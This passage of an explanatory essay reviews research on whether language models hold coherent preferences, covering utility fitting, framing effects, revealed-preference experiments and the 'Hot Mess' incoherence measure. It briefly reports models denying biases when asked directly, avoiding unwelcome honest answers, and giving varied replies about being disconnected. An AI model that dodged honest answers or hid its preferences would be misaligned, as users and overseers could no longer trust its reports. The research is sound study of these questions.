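| Transitivity | How often three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle | Fewer cycles, below 1% in the largest models |
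| Fit | How well the fitted utilities predicted choices held back from the fitting | More accurate |
| Expected utility | How far a lottery's utility was from the expected utility of its outcomes | Closer |
| Open-ended choices | How often a free answer named the outcome with the highest utility | More often, over 60% in the largest models |

The result for transitivity is impressive because a model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of cases, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers about three outcomes are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also predicted models' utilities from their internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This suggests that the ranking reflects something inside the model as well as a pattern in its answers.

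### What forced choices and averages can hide

The evidence for completeness is much weaker, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot leave a pair unranked. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is only a proxy and that decisive answers might still be arbitrary. An agent with many gaps in its preferences would score well on decisiveness if it used the same habit to settle every pair it could not rank, while an agent with complete preferences would score badly if it was indifferent between many outcomes.

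Researchers could learn more from a version of the small-improvement test. Suppose a model picks clowning and accountancy equally often, and still does so after the accountant's salary rises by $1,000, but always prefers the better-paid accountancy post to the original one. The Thurstonian formula cannot fit these answers. If the model picks each accountancy post as often as clowning, the formula must give all three jobs the same mean utility, so it predicts that the model will also pick the two accountancy posts equally often.

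The lack of a neutral answer may also have created some of the rankings. Mazeika and colleagues inferred that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment that made similar comparisons on two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced the model to favour one side, some countries' lives ranked above others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the scores were more even. The neutral answer meant that the lives were equally valuable, so choosing it indicates indifference rather than a gap in the model's preferences. It may also be the answer that developers train models to give. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly.

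Averaging can make answers look more orderly than they are. Suppose a model chooses x over y in 60 per cent of samples, y over z in 60 per cent and x over z in 70 per cent. Its majority answers form a ranking, but one randomly drawn answer to each question would produce a cycle 22 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The test of fit would not reveal this, because it uses only which outcome the model chose more often. This is less of a problem for the largest models, which answered more decisively.

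Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording mattered by translating the questions into six other languages, changing the punctuation and option labels, rephrasing the questions and placing them after long passages of software engineering text. For both GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the utilities stayed closely correlated across these changes. Yet *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models chose the second option in 4.3 per cent of responses to one prompt and 68.8 per cent of responses to a logically equivalent one, with 1,640 responses to each. These findings can both be right, because a ranking of hundreds of outcomes can remain much the same while a new description reverses a particular choice. Rewording the disease problem affected philosophers' choices in a similar way. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) also cites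 earlier work in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how researchers asked about them.

### Preferences that models act on

A model's answers about kayaks and global poverty have no consequences for it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore asked 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, to choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. The tasks included answering questions like those on Quora and doing professional work from the GDPval benchmark.

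On the Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences. But some of the weaker models tended to choose the first option, or the second, regardless of content. When the researchers excluded the models with the strongest bias of this kind, the correlation for the Quora-style questions weakened slightly to −0.60. For the professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

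Wang and colleagues prefer the results with every model included, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe behaviour, but the cause matters if the aim is to learn whether capable reasoners resolve conflicts between their preferences. A model that picks the first option because of its position has no conflict to resolve, so a better model that stops doing this will produce fewer cycles without having reconciled conflicting preferences.

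Consistent preferences can also come from avoiding a conflict. All 20 models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. A woman who always changes the subject when a friend mentions his novel is consistent too, but she hasn't decided how to weigh honesty against kindness.

Other studies from 2026 are less favourable to the idea that models have a ranking that guides what they do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities in much the same way, presenting each sampled pair in both orders and counting any reply that was not a clear choice as half a vote for each option. This is a sensible way to handle garbled replies, but it would make a considered refusal to choose look like indifference. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman then used the models' preferences as incentives to perform better and found no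 reliable effect. They also report that Yamin and colleagues, who studied revealed preferences at the same time, found only moderate coherence.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines a different ability, that of making judgements on behalf of a person who has described her preferences. Inconsistent judgements may mean that a model represents her badly, but they are little evidence about whether the model's own preferences are coherent.

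### Errors that vary from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem at first to contradict these findings. Working at the AI company Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, they asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

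Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, which is squared bias plus variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an error of 9, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an error of 9, but all from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a related measure based on probabilities.

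They tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence was higher on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might be just because hard tasks produce scattered errors, so the researchers also split the attempts at each task by length. The longer attempts were more incoherent even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

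On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate survey, people tended to rate more intelligent AI systems, animals, people and organisations as less coherent. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that a thermostat would rate as more coherent than Google because it has one simple aim. If so, the ratings may partly reflect how many aims an entity has rather than how badly they conflict.

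In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is easy to confuse with the ordinary one. A model that almost never errs can have an incoherence score near 1 if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0. In the comments, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Another defended the results, saying that the link with task length was extremely robust and that greater intelligence did not consistently make errors less scattered.

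*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between longer and shorter attempts, in which the longer ones showed more error-incoherence. A long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, so longer attempts might vary more because of the questions and not because of the models. The researchers' experiment with reasoning budgets avoids part of this problem, because they set how much each model could reason. Larger budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

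None of this directly contradicts Mazeika and colleagues, because error-incoherence does not measure cycles or gaps in preferences. A model that chose A over B, B over C and C over A in every run would have cyclic preferences with no variation between runs. Another might have a complete ranking of outcomes without cycles and still make scattered mistakes in chemistry. The two groups still differ over what to expect from future systems. Mazeika and colleagues think that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, while Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to serve no stable goal. But Mazeika and colleagues mostly collected one-letter answers, and Hägele and colleagues measured errors on tasks with a known solution, so neither group tested whether a model keeps to one ranking over a long task.

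### Where a model's ranking comes from

The models in *Utility Engineering* answered each question separately, with no record of their other answers and no way to change their preferences between questions. They therefore could not have noticed and corrected a cycle in their preferences, and any coherence in their answers was already present when the experiment began.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, which they tentatively attribute to overlap in the models' training text. They also showed that training can directly change how a model ranks outcomes. They simulated a citizens' assembly, recorded how its members voted on pairs of outcomes, and trained a model to reproduce those votes. The model's political preferences moved towards the assembly's, even in scenarios outside the training data. It acquired these preferences by imitation,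 without having to weigh conflicting preferences against each other.

Wang and colleagues think some preferences emerge without anyone intending them, such as a dislike of tedious tasks, which developers would hardly want. But training can still produce preferences that no one intended. The researchers could not tell when these preferences arose because they had no versions of the models from before the later stages of training to compare.

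The safety questions in *The Hot Mess of AI* come closer to a conflict of values. When the researchers removed the answer options, they had no fixed target against which to define bias, but they could still measure how much the answers varied. The answers varied more on questions that led to longer reasoning. Sonnet 4 gave a different reply in nearly every run when asked about being disconnected. It might have been picking arbitrarily where its preferences had a gap, or different lines of argument might have led it to different conclusions, as the order of arguments did for the woman deciding between a piano and a donation.

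A direct test would start with a model whose choices conflict. Researchers could have it reason about the conflict before choosing again, vary the order of the arguments, and compare its choices with those of an identical model that answered without reasoning. If only the reasoning model arrived at a ranking, and the ranking was the same regardless of the arguments' order, training alone could not easily explain the change.
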